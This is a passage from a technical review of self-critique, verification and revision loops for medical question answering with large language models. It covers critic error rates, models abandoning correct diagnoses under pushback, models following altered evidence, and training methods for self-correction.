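Accuracy can rise while support from the retrieved text falls. In *Improving TCM question answering through tree-organized self-reflective retrieval with LLMs*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a loop on 600 licensing exam questions in traditional Chinese medicine. GPT-4 discards irrelevant search results, writes an answer, and rewrites it if the results do not support it. With these checks, the search system's accuracy rose from 70.17% to 75.67%, or 33 more correct answers. But faithfulness, an automatic measure of how well the retrieved text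 supports the answer, fell from 0.546 to 0.534. The drop is small, but rejecting unsupported answers should have raised this score.

The lack of a supporting passage does not refute a claim, so a critic has to recognise when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it. This is difficult for both models and doctors.

In the VeriFact study, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's notes. "Not supported" included contradictions and partly supported claims. When at least one clinician chose this label, agreement was only 31% to 34%. VeriFact often assigned "not supported" where the clinicians chose "not addressed". On summaries written by doctors, combining the two labels raised VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians by 10 to 15 percentage points, to about 79%.

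VeriFact did much better on AI-written summaries, where it matched the final labels for 92.7% of sentences. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. The final labels came from a majority vote with further review of disputed cases, which removes some of the random error in individual judgements, so the higher figure does not necessarily make VeriFact a better checker than the clinicians.

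Poor passages can also make a critic perform worse than it would with none. Deka and Singh trained classifiers to label medical claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed. The classifiers' average macro-F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally) was 0.547 when they saw only the claim, 0.692 with trusted reference evidence and 0.386 with passages from a PubMed search.

Language models that returned only a label scored 0.331, 0.648 and 0.343 under the same conditions, so the PubMed passages barely helped them. Both kinds of system were able to use good evidence, but the search rarely supplied it. For claims with a known source article, that article was among the top ten results only 22% of the time. The search helped most with claims based on research abstracts and often made results worse for claims from public health news, which PubMed does not cover well.

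### When a citation does not support the claim

A claim can also come with a real quotation that does not fully support it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions based on four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and required an exact quotation for every clinical claim. A program checked whether the quotation appeared in the guideline, and an AI judge decided whether it supported the whole claim.

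| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims the quotation fully supported | Including support found elsewhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

In most failures, the quotation supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the drug, dose and purpose but did not include the starting week. Less often, a model turned a weak recommendation into a strong one or applied advice for one group of patients to everyone.

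The last column also counts claims that the judge found fully supported elsewhere in the guideline sections given to the model. A critic would flag almost two-thirds of Claude Opus 5's claims if it saw only the quotations, but about 15% if it saw the full sections.

The judge appears fairly reliable for this task. On 70 cases, it agreed with two human annotators (Cohen's kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85). However, both annotators were on the research team. The conditions were also favourable, because every question came from a guideline section the search was likely to find.

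Incomplete citations are common outside this experiment too. Zhang and colleagues cite SourceCheckup, a 2025 system by Wu and colleagues that uses an AI judge to check the web sources in medical answers. Wu's team found that at least half of the responses were not fully supported by their sources.

Critiques can have the same problem. A critic might quote a guideline that recommends a drug for most patients, then criticise a draft for not giving it to a patient with kidney failure. The quotation would be real but would not support the criticism. A program could split the critique into claims and check them against the guideline, just as it would check the draft's claims. Neither Self-MedRAG nor VeReaFine does this.

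### How often does the critic get it wrong?

For *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts checked GPT-4.1's verdicts on 200 claim-reference pairs. Precision was 87.3% and recall 85.6%. If "supported" is the positive label, GPT-4.1 failed to recognise support for 14.4% of the claims that had it.

Such errors add up over a whole answer. Suppose a draft has five claims, all of them supported, and the critic wrongly rejects each one with a probability of 14.4%, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is

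1 − 0.856⁵ = 54%

Under Self-MedRAG's rule, the answer would need another round only if at least two claims failed, which would happen about 15% of the time. Requiring support for every claim would send back more than half of these fully supported answers.

Vladika and colleagues come close to directly counting unsupported critiques. GPT-4o answered questions using guidelines, split each answer into claims, and labelled every claim true or false with the help of seven newly retrieved passages. It rewrote and rechecked the claims it had labelled false, up to three times, before revising the answer. Medical experts reviewed the verdicts and the final answers.

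| Questions | False verdicts that experts confirmed | Wrong claims that the critic caught | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts | 66% | 78% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 47% | 10% | 0% |
| 40 from real tumour board cases | 85% | 46% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 86% | 52% | 7.7% | 3% |

The experts rejected between none and about a third of the criticisms, depending on the set. They rejected none on the second set, but only seven answers there had any claim marked false. On the three sets not used for tuning, the critic missed about half of the wrong claims.

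The figures cover true-or-false verdicts. A written critique like AMIE's can also contain a bad reason for a correct verdict or a wrong correction, so its error rate could be higher.

False alarms are common even when the critic rarely rejects a correct claim, because most claims are correct. On the tuning set, about 8% of claims were wrong. The critic caught 78% of these and wrongly rejected 4% of the correct ones. In 1,000 such claims, it would correctly flag about 62 and wrongly flag about 37, so more than a third of its criticisms would be unfounded. If a better model made only 20 errors in 1,000 claims, the same critic would correctly flag about 16 and wrongly flag about 39, so about 70% of its criticisms would be unfounded.

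The prompt affects the balance between missed errors and false alarms. Without worked examples in its prompt, the critic caught only 44% of the wrong claims, but experts confirmed 95% of its "false" verdicts. With four examples, it caught 78%, but the share confirmed fell to 61%. Vladika and colleagues chose the version that caught more errors, because the rewriting step can dismiss a false alarm.

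That usually worked with GPT-4o, which made none of the wrongly flagged claims false on three of the sets and 17% false on the tumour board cases. Other models were less dependable. On the tuning set, MedGemma 27B made 44% of its wrongly flagged claims false and Llama 3 70B made 50% false, though each had only a few such claims.

A critic that judges the safety of a whole answer can raise far more false alarms. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes an AI judge that rated 44% of 120 clinical responses unsafe, while the majority of clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught all of the responses in that 6.7%, but only 15% of its warnings were correct. It assessed safety, not whether documents supported the answer, so its error rate does not apply directly to claim checking.

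### Does evidence make the critique better?

Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with Self-Refine, which does not check each claim against new passages. Both methods started from the same RAG answers to 135 questions about 20 patient cases. GPT-4o graded the results using 1,337 criteria from AMEGA, a benchmark that tests whether answers follow medical guidelines.

| Model | Initial score | Change with claim checking | Change with Self-Refine |
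|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | +1.1 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | +1.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | +2.4 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | +4.4 | +0.8 |

Claim checking was significantly better than Self-Refine for MedGemma and the small Llama model, but significantly worse for GPT-4o. The differences for the Gemini models were not significant. Llama gained the most, possibly because a small model has more gaps in its knowledge for the documents to fill.

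The scoring method may explain GPT-4o's result. AMEGA gives points for the items an answer includes. Self-Refine can add items the draft left out, while claim checking only corrects what is already there.

The scores are less useful for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro started with a lower score than Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller and older model, and Vladika and colleagues suggest that their prompts suited the GPT models better. GPT-4o also graded the answers, so it may have favoured its own style.

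## Revising the answer: anchoring, over-correction and bad evidence

After the critique, a program can have the model rewrite the whole answer, edit only the claims the critic faulted, or write a new answer from the evidence. This choice determines how much of the draft, including its mistakes, stays in the revised answer.

### Three ways to write a revision

AMIE rewrites the whole answer with the draft in view. This suits a treatment plan, because a change of diagnosis usually affects the tests, referral and follow-up. But the model can also change parts that the critic approved.

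Vladika and colleagues' system and RARR make narrower edits, which leave the rest of the answer intact. But these edits cannot add a missing warning, and they may correct a diagnosis without changing the plan written for the old one.

Med-PaLM 2's chain of retrieval discards the draft and answers from document summaries.

| Form of revision | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite with the draft in view | Agreement between the parts of the answer | Keeping the draft's errors, or changing its correct parts |
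| Edits to faulted claims | Claims the critic accepted | Leaving gaps, or creating contradictions |
| Fresh answer from the evidence | Independence from the draft's errors | Losing correct points the search missed, or trusting a bad document |

A model may also ignore the critique. *Seq@K* (2026) reports that in coding tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the failed attempt before them, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code. A program can easily detect an identical answer, but someone has to read a reworded one to check whether it addresses the criticism.

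### Anchoring on the draft

Singhal and colleagues report no scores showing how much Med-PaLM 2 gained from hiding the draft. The AMIE teams kept the draft in the prompt and did not report trying to hide it, so no medical experiment shows which approach is better.

The closest direct comparison uses picture puzzles. *AhaPro* (2026) stopped two models after they had reached a wrong answer and run into evidence against it. The models then continued with or without their earlier reasoning in the prompt. Both versions of the prompt included the puzzle and a standard description of the conflicting evidence.

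Removing the earlier reasoning made Qwen 3.7 Plus 31.7 percentage points less likely to keep its wrong answer, and Qwen 3.8 Max 38.6 points less likely. The share of answers they corrected rose only slightly, so the models mostly gave up their wrong answer without finding the right one. Removal also caused more errors in puzzles where the model had been right. The samples were small: 60 wrong and 22 correct answers for Qwen 3.7 Plus, and 44 wrong and 31 correct for Qwen 3.8 Max.

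*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) describes a similar problem in conversations where the user reveals a task bit by bit. The model's early replies are based on incomplete information, and they still influence its later replies after the user has supplied the rest. The paper cites experiments in which leaving out those early replies recovered much of the lost accuracy. A clinical draft is usually based on the full case, so there is less reason to expect that hiding the draft would help as much.

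*Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) offers a design that could be used to test anchoring on clinical questions. Before giving the model advice, the researchers show it its earlier answer in full, only the conclusion, the same text attributed to someone else, or filler of the same length. Comparing these conditions would show whether the model anchors on its reasoning, on its conclusion or on the fact that the answer is its own.

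Anchoring can also affect the critic. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the critic in Self-Refine accepted the first draft on most questions, as GPT-4o did in Zhan and colleagues' medical tests. One prompt in *ATLAS* therefore tells the critic to set the draft's reasoning aside, form a fresh view, and then return to the draft to look for its weakest step, hidden assumptions and unused information.

Under the same prompt, the critic cannot accept any answer until there are at least three drafts. This guarantees further attempts, but it also forces the critic to reject correct early drafts, which risks over-correction.

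### Correct answers lost to a challenge

Over-correction is easiest to measure when researchers supply criticism they know is wrong. In most medical experiments of this kind, a simulated patient or doctor objects to the model's answer. This resembles a revision loop with a mistaken critic, since in both cases the prompt contains an answer and an objection to it.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model listed five possible diagnoses in order. A simulated patient then pushed back for three turns without adding symptoms or test results. In some conversations the patient named a wrong diagnosis, and in others the patient only expressed mild doubt, like a user asking "are you sure?"

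The doubt alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. When the patient named a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time. They often moved to a third diagnosis instead. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the patient's suggestion in 15.7% of these conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 10.7% and 29.5%.

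Some of these changes corrected a wrong diagnosis, but accuracy fell overall. On the MedQA cases, the close wrong suggestion lowered every model's accuracy by between 11.3 and 31.9 percentage points, with drops of about 12 points each for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The team ran the models with thinking modes off, so these losses may not apply when the same models reason before replying.

High confidence did not reliably stop the models from abandoning a diagnosis. After mild doubt, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5% of the diagnoses it had given the top confidence rating. MedGemma-27B abandoned 26.7%, compared with 1.9% when the patient asked a neutral follow-up question. A loop that protects only high-confidence drafts would therefore still lose many of them.

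### When the criticism comes from an expert

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, tested the effect of authority. Seven models received 1,035 cases in several parts and diagnosed them without being given answer options. The researchers then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. The models could change their answer, keep it or decline to answer.

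The table gives losses as a share of all cases, including those the model had diagnosed incorrectly from the start.

| Model | Clinicians: correct diagnosis became wrong | Clinicians: correct diagnosis became no answer | Neighbours: correct diagnosis lost either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.2% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.7% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 30.9% | 7.4% | 1.6% |
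| Med42-70B | 33.1% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

GPT-5-mini dropped about a fifth of its correct diagnoses after receiving the clinicians' advice, and MedGemma-27B dropped almost 60%, judging by the models' accuracy in a separate run without advice. When MedGemma replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the wrong one matched the clinicians' suggestion 97.2% of the time.

The source of the advice explains only part of the difference. In a control with GPT-5-mini, the team changed only the description of the advisers. Final accuracy was 64.9% when they were described as clinicians and 71.8% when they were described as neighbours, a gap about half the size of the one in the main experiment.

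These results raise a concern about AMIE's oncology prompt, which presents the model's own critique as feedback from an expert clinician. The label may make the model more likely to accept corrections, including mistaken ones. The size of the effect could differ, however, because AMIE's critique contains reasons, while the advice in *ROUNDS* was little more than a name.

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results on medical training. Manoranjan and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations with a close wrong suggestion, compared with 79.2% for Gemma-3-27B, the general model it was built from. In *ROUNDS*, the medical models were the most vulnerable, but all except the two smallest resisted the neighbours about as well as GPT-5-mini did. Medical training may make a model less likely to change its answer for a patient and more likely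 to change it for a doctor. *ROUNDS* did not include the general versions of its medical models, so it cannot confirm this.

Several critics who agree can sway a model more than one critic can. When Fang and colleagues described a panel of five clinicians to GPT-5-mini, its accuracy rose from 62.4% with one clinician in favour of the correct diagnosis to 90.0% with four, although the patient's symptoms and test results stayed the same. In a loop, five critiques from copies of one model could all contain the same mistake, so their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right.

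### Why the flip rates differ so much

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) found far fewer reversals. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open models, using 500 general medical questions from US government health websites. After a model answered correctly, a user challenged it once with a false claim. The models switched to the claim in 6.99% of trials, with rates ranging from 0.41% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.12% for a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

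The questions probably explain part of the difference. Many of Ping and colleagues' questions were about facts of a named disease, while Manoranjan and colleagues' cases required a diagnosis. Ping and colleagues also used one challenge instead of three and counted only switches to the user's claim. Within their experiment, the rate varied by type of question. It was 16.6% for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk, and no more than 5.5% for any other category. These rates also include trials with the false claim in the first message.

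The team analysed the reasoning of two models and found that reversals were most common when a model devoted many of its sentences to re-examining its own answer. The reversal rate was below 2% when there was little such reflection and about 77% when it took up more than 40% of the sentences. Reflection may not cause the reversals, since a model already likely to reverse its answer may write more about its supposed mistake. But the pattern is a reason to ask a critic about the medical facts rather than whether its answer was wrong.

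Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, used a gentler challenge. They offered 17 models one new answer option at a time and asked them each time whether to keep their answer or switch. GPT-5.2 ended with 89.8% of MedQA questions correct, almost the same as the 90.5% it scored when shown all the options at once. GPT-4o fell from 85.5% to 80.0%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 73.6% to 56.3%.

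They also tested whether the models could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Each model first correctly rejected a wrong option by choosing "none of the above", then received another suggestion. On difficult cases from the JAMA family of medical journals, the results were:

| Model | Accepted a correct suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% |
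| Qwen3-32B | 47.2% | 47.2% |

Qwen3-32B was equally likely to accept good and bad suggestions, so a critic's suggestions would improve its answers only if the critic was right more often than wrong. GPT-5.2 could filter out most of the bad suggestions, while GPT-4o accepted about half of them.

Models revise their answers much better when they receive new clinical information. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026), an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues, gave models the question first and then the details of the case over several turns. On MedQA, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 6.2% of answers from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 30.9% and 3.5%. The small Qwen2.5-3B still changed more answers from right to wrong (16.0%) than from wrong to right (9.6%). Most of these models could therefore revise sensibly when they had a medical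 reason to.

### Limiting over-correction

Zhang compared five revision prompts on 11 models in a yes-or-no reading test. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral prompt lowered it the least. With prompts that pushed harder for a change, models lost more correct answers than they gained. In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges turned correct answers to short factual questions into wrong ones but did not fix wrong answers.

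*Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that even an uninformative challenge can help a model correct itself if it is allowed to reason before replying. This does not necessarily contradict *Not One Belief*, which used short factual questions that leave little to reason about.

In another control, Fang and colleagues named the correct diagnosis alongside the wrong one, without saying who supported either. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 82.9%, and that of the small medical model Med42-8B rose from 9.8% to 66.1%. A revision prompt can likewise name the draft's diagnosis and the critic's without attributing either. This would help less than in the experiment, because sometimes neither diagnosis would be correct.

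Ping and colleagues placed the verified answer in the model's instructions in half of their trials. This reduced reversals only from 7.80% to 6.30%, so even a perfect search would leave most reversals in place.

Zhang also trained classifiers, or gates, to decide from the draft whether a model should revise it. On the reading test, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the gate selected raised it to 86.0%. But on a test of causal reasoning, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B from 56.1% to 83.7%, and using the gate eliminated the entire gain. It is unclear from the records whether Zhang tested the gates on questions kept separate from their training, so the gains may be overstated.

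Wrong interventions can reduce accuracy by less than correct ones improve it. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated doctor-patient conversations using MedQA cases. Correct interventions improved diagnostic accuracy by up to 40%, while wrong or biased ones lowered it by up to 6%. These are the largest effects in each direction, so they do not show the effect of an average critique.

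### When the retrieved evidence is wrong

A model revising an answer has to weigh the retrieved text against what it learned in training. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's draft is right with probability m, the document is right with probability d, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, the probability that the draft is right is

m(1 − d) ÷ [m(1 − d) + d(1 − m)]

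If a model is 95% reliable and a document is 80% reliable, the model's draft is right in 83% of their disagreements. The draft is right in only 7% if the model is 60% reliable and the document is a guideline that is 95% reliable. The model should follow the more reliable source, but how reliable a document is for a particular patient is seldom clear, as in GPT-4o's mistake over the prolactin level.

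Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models will follow evidence that conflicts with basic knowledge. They began with 203 questions about whether one treatment leads to better, worse or similar results than another, each with the clinical trials needed to answer it. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trials with one of four kinds of substitute:

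- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment for a different condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin

This produced 809 altered questions. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

Without the trials in the prompt, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the altered questions than for the originals. With the trials included, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment, whatever the substitute. When the substitute was a poison, up to 80% of the responses did not indicate that anything was wrong.

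In a smaller analysis, the team tracked Qwen2.5-7B's internal representation of the word "toaster" as the model read the altered trials. After about six mentions, a classifier that separates treatments from ordinary objects classified it as a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from medical trials did not have this effect, so the model seems to have been responding to the consistent story in the evidence.

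Following the text is sometimes reasonable here, because an invented word could be the name of a new drug, and a question that begins "given these studies" can mean "what do these studies report?" The more serious finding is that the models treated mustard gas much like an unfamiliar drug name. The substitutions are far cruder than most errors in a real search, where a passage is more likely to concern the wrong age group or an old dose. The experiment therefore shows how strongly these models followed the prompt, but not how often retrieval would mislead them in practice.

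### Attempts to make models more sceptical

Mo and colleagues prompted the models to question whether each claim was plausible and to prefer "uncertain" when the evidence looked weak. This prompt raised the rate of "uncertain" answers more than any other prompt with evidence. But even then, no model chose "uncertain" more than 13 percentage points more often for the altered treatments than for the real ones. Giving the model the role of an experienced clinician and reviewer made no difference.

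They then tested two more remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked for implausible or dangerous evidence and added a warning to the prompt. In the other, the model first answered from its own knowledge, and the program placed that answer beside the evidence. With both remedies, the models' reasoning was more likely to identify the problem with the evidence, and the models were slightly more likely to answer "uncertain", but they still tended to follow the trials.

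The second remedy is similar to revising with the draft in view. Hiding the draft, as Med-PaLM 2 does, protects the answer from the draft's errors, but seeing the draft might also reduce the influence of a bad document. Mo and colleagues' result suggests that this effect is weak, at least in small models.

Answering before seeing the evidence may still help a model examine a suspicious source, although it does not make the model less likely to accept a false claim overall. In Ping and colleagues' experiment, a false claim in the user's first message misled the models in 1.99% of trials, and adding several fabricated sources raised this to 3.08%. When the claim came after the model had answered, adding the sources instead lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The two models with readable reasoning also devoted more of it to assessing the user's claim and sources when these came after their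 answer (24.1% of sentences compared with 18.2%).

### Drift in open answers

A revision can make an open-ended answer worse without making any claim false. It may add tests the patient does not need, bury the main advice, or drop the condition under which a statement holds, as Vicuna did in Ji and colleagues' example about newborns.

Prompts often lead the model to add material, as AMIE's ophthalmology prompts do. The self-revision prompt in *RefineBench* (2025) lets the model stop only if there is "absolutely nothing left to refine", which is rarely true of a long answer.

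*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) tested repeated revision in general writing. Models edited documents in ten steps of five edits each, and people compared the results with the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but its many insertions changed the meaning of the text and lowered its ratings. GPT-4o's edits were correct less often, but it changed less of the text and its improvements were more stable. Readers disliked heavy insertions from every model, even when the added text was correct.

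Medical evaluations do not always penalise length in this way. Med-PaLM 2's answers to 140 consumer questions had a median length of 794 characters, against 337.5 for physicians' answers. In a larger comparison, physicians preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, but rated the physicians' answers better at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information. The model's answers did not come from a revision loop, but they show that a longer answer can be rated higher on most criteria while containing more inaccurate or irrelevant material.

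Successive updates can also leave an answer inconsistent. When a set of trials was too long for one prompt, Mo and colleagues had the model update its answer as it read further articles. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrote in its full answer that a complication was more common with the treatment, but gave "lower" as its final label. For open answers, they also told the model to write the final text as if all the information came from a single source, so a reader could not tell which article had prompted a change.

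Editing only the claims that the critique faulted is the best-tested protection against drift in medical answers, and it made few answers worse in Vladika and colleagues' experiments. A program that rewrites the whole answer could split the draft and the revision into claims, list what the model added or removed, and check that the critique includes a reason for each change. This would catch a lost warning that an overall quality score might miss. The program would also need a separate check for correct but unnecessary additions, since a critique that recommends an extra test will always include a reason for it.

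## Models trained to critique and revise their own answers

Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a review prompt, which did not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next. Training can change those weights so that a model critiques and revises its answer within a single call, without a program to request each step.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a set of finished examples. Preference training uses pairs of texts and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

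Each method needs a way to tell good corrections from bad ones, and most medical teams use exam questions with known answers.

### Self-BioRAG: critique as markers in the text

Self-BioRAG is a medical version of Self-RAG, which adds markers to its text to judge retrieval and support. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving medical reasoning through retrieval and self-reflection with retrieval-augmented large language models* that the original Self-RAG did not transfer well to medicine. It averaged 37.8% on MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU-Med, compared with 39.3% for Llama 2, the model it was built from.

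The team collected about 120,000 biomedical instructions with answers and had GPT-4 label 5,000 of them. A separate critic learned four kinds of marker from these labels:

| Judgement | Possible markers |
|---|---|
| Does the question need a search? | Yes, no, continue |
| Is the passage relevant? | Relevant, irrelevant |
| Does the passage support the answer? | Fully, partially, not at all |
| How useful is the answer? | 1 to 5 |

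The critic then labelled the whole collection. The team discarded examples with invalid markers and trained a second model, the generator, on the remaining 84,000. The generator learned to write both answers and markers, so the critic is not needed after training.

When a question arrives, the generator searches if "yes" has more than 20% of the combined probability of "yes" and "no". MedCPT returns ten passages, and the program scores each one:

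S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

The three terms cover relevance, support and usefulness. Each s is the share of probability the model gives to the best marker of that kind, such as "fully supported", and each w is a weight set in advance. The model answers from the highest-scoring passage and its own knowledge. Self-BioRAG therefore uses critique to choose evidence, but it does not revise its answers.

The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 46.5%, 7.2 points higher than Llama 2. To find the source of the gain, the team removed components one by one without restoring any.

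| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full Self-BioRAG | 46.5% |
| Without the markers | 45.2% |
| Also with Wikipedia in place of medical documents | 43.6% |
| Also with a general retriever in place of MedCPT | 42.1% |
| Also without the medical instructions | 39.2% |

Removing the markers lowered the score by 1.3 points, the smallest drop of the four. Most of the improvement came from medical documents, a medical retriever and medical training text.

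The search marker also worked poorly on MedMCQA. Self-BioRAG used retrieved evidence for only about 8% of the questions and scored 42.1%, but it scored 47.2% when the team forced it to search every time. On MedQA, forced searching lowered its score from 43.6% to 40.1%.

### Learning from corrected mistakes

In *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) used a revision loop to produce training examples. They took exam questions from the training sets of MedQA and MedMCQA, removed those that three small models all answered correctly, and rewrote the rest as 40,000 open-ended questions with one correct answer each.

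GPT-4o answered each question, then accepted or rejected the answer in a separate prompt that included the reference answer. If it rejected the answer, the program chose one of four instructions at random: try a new approach, return to an earlier line of reasoning, verify the current one, or criticise and correct it. Each attempt allowed up to three such steps, and the program discarded a question after three failed attempts.

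This loop uses reference answers to stop as soon as the answer is correct, as did the early self-correction experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised. That is legitimate here because the reference answers are used only to produce training data, and the finished model does not have access to them on the test.

GPT-4o rewrote each successful attempt as one continuous train of thought, with words like "hmm" and "wait" where the reasoning changed direction. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 of these texts, then used the other 20,000 questions for reinforcement learning. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong answer 0.1, and a response that gave no reasoning before its answer 0. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sound.

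The table compares training texts with and without corrections.

| Training text | Average length in tokens | MedQA after fine-tuning | MedQA after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | 58.7% | – |
| Final response only | 82 | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| First-attempt reasoning | 281 | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Reasoning with corrections | 712 | 69.0% | 72.6% |

The full method gained 13.9 points over the original model. Training on first-attempt reasoning gained 10.0, which leaves 3.9 points for the corrections. This may overstate the benefit of the corrections, because the first-attempt training data may have included wrong answers. The paper's notation suggests that the comparison used GPT-4o's first attempts whether or not the checker had accepted them.

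HuatuoGPT-o1's examples contain only corrections that eventually worked. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Med-REFL*, also trained models on corrections that failed. For each MedQA training question, a model explored a tree of possible reasoning steps. The program scored each step s by the answers it led to:

v(s) = (correct paths through s − incorrect paths through s) ÷ all paths through s

A step scores 0.5 if six of eight paths through it reach the correct answer, and −0.5 if only two do. A model uses the low scores to find the first mistake in a wrong answer. The program then returns to the step before the mistake and tries other branches. A model writes a reflection explaining the change in approach.

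Each preference pair contrasts a reflection that leads to the correct answer with one that leads to another mistake. The team added pairs of ordinary good and bad reasoning, bringing the total to 33,000. Training Llama-3.1-8B on its own reflections worked better than training it on reflections from larger models, possibly because a model learns more easily from text in its own style.

The average gain across seven models and seven medical tests was 2.25 points. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B gained the most, rising from 50.8% to 54.4%. Medical training also raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on logic puzzles from 25.0% to 28.0%, so the model seems to have learned something more general than medical facts.

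The team then tested whether the models could correct a finished answer. They took MedQA questions that the models had answered incorrectly and added an instruction to rethink, which began with "Wait!" The last row of the table is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | With Med-REFL | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | With Med-REFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that the model changed | 5.4% | 10.1% | 9.5% | 14.2% |
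| Changed answers that were correct | 7.9% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Wrong answers fixed | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Training more than doubled the share of errors fixed, but HuatuoGPT-o1 still left about 97% of errors uncorrected. When it changed an answer, the new answer was right 21.5% of the time, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the other four options in the five-option version of MedQA. The test included only questions with wrong first answers, so it cannot measure how often the model changes correct answers to wrong ones.

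These late corrections are too rare to explain HuatuoGPT-o1's gain of 4.2 points on MedQA. The training had more effect when the mistake came earlier. On two sets of 500 questions, the team made the model continue from a flawed reasoning step. Training raised its accuracy from 46.2% to 56.9% on one set and from 25.9% to 30.5% on the other.

In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report much larger gains from far fewer examples. They collected mistakes that Qwen2.5-32B made when answering MedMCQA questions and filling in missing terms in doctors' replies to patients. They told the model it was wrong and had it write a question about the knowledge it needed. The model answered that question without seeing the original one, then corrected its mistake. They kept an example only if the correction matched the reference and succeeded in at least 80% of repeated trials.

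Each training text contains the mistake, the model's question, its answer and the correction. Fine-tuning on 2,000 such texts raised Qwen2.5-7B's MedQA score from 57.0% to 75.5%. The score was 57.3% when the texts omitted both the question and the answer, 63.7% when they kept only the question, and 61.8% when they kept only the answer.

On this evidence, reflection accounts for almost the whole gain, but the result is hard to reconcile with others. Med-REFL raised the same model's score on the five-option version of MedQA by only 2.9 points, despite using many more training examples. MedReflect's 7-billion-parameter model also scored 77.1% on MedMCQA, compared with 66.2% for the general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Two thousand examples can add little medical knowledge, so a gain this large needs replication.

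At least one of the baseline scores in MedReflect looks wrong. The paper lists 55.6% for Qwen2.5-7B on PubMedQA, while Chen and colleagues list 72.7% and Yang and colleagues found 74.1%. The same 55.6% appears as the model's MedMCQA score, which suggests a copying error. With a baseline of 72.7%, the gain on PubMedQA would shrink from 19.7 points to 2.6.

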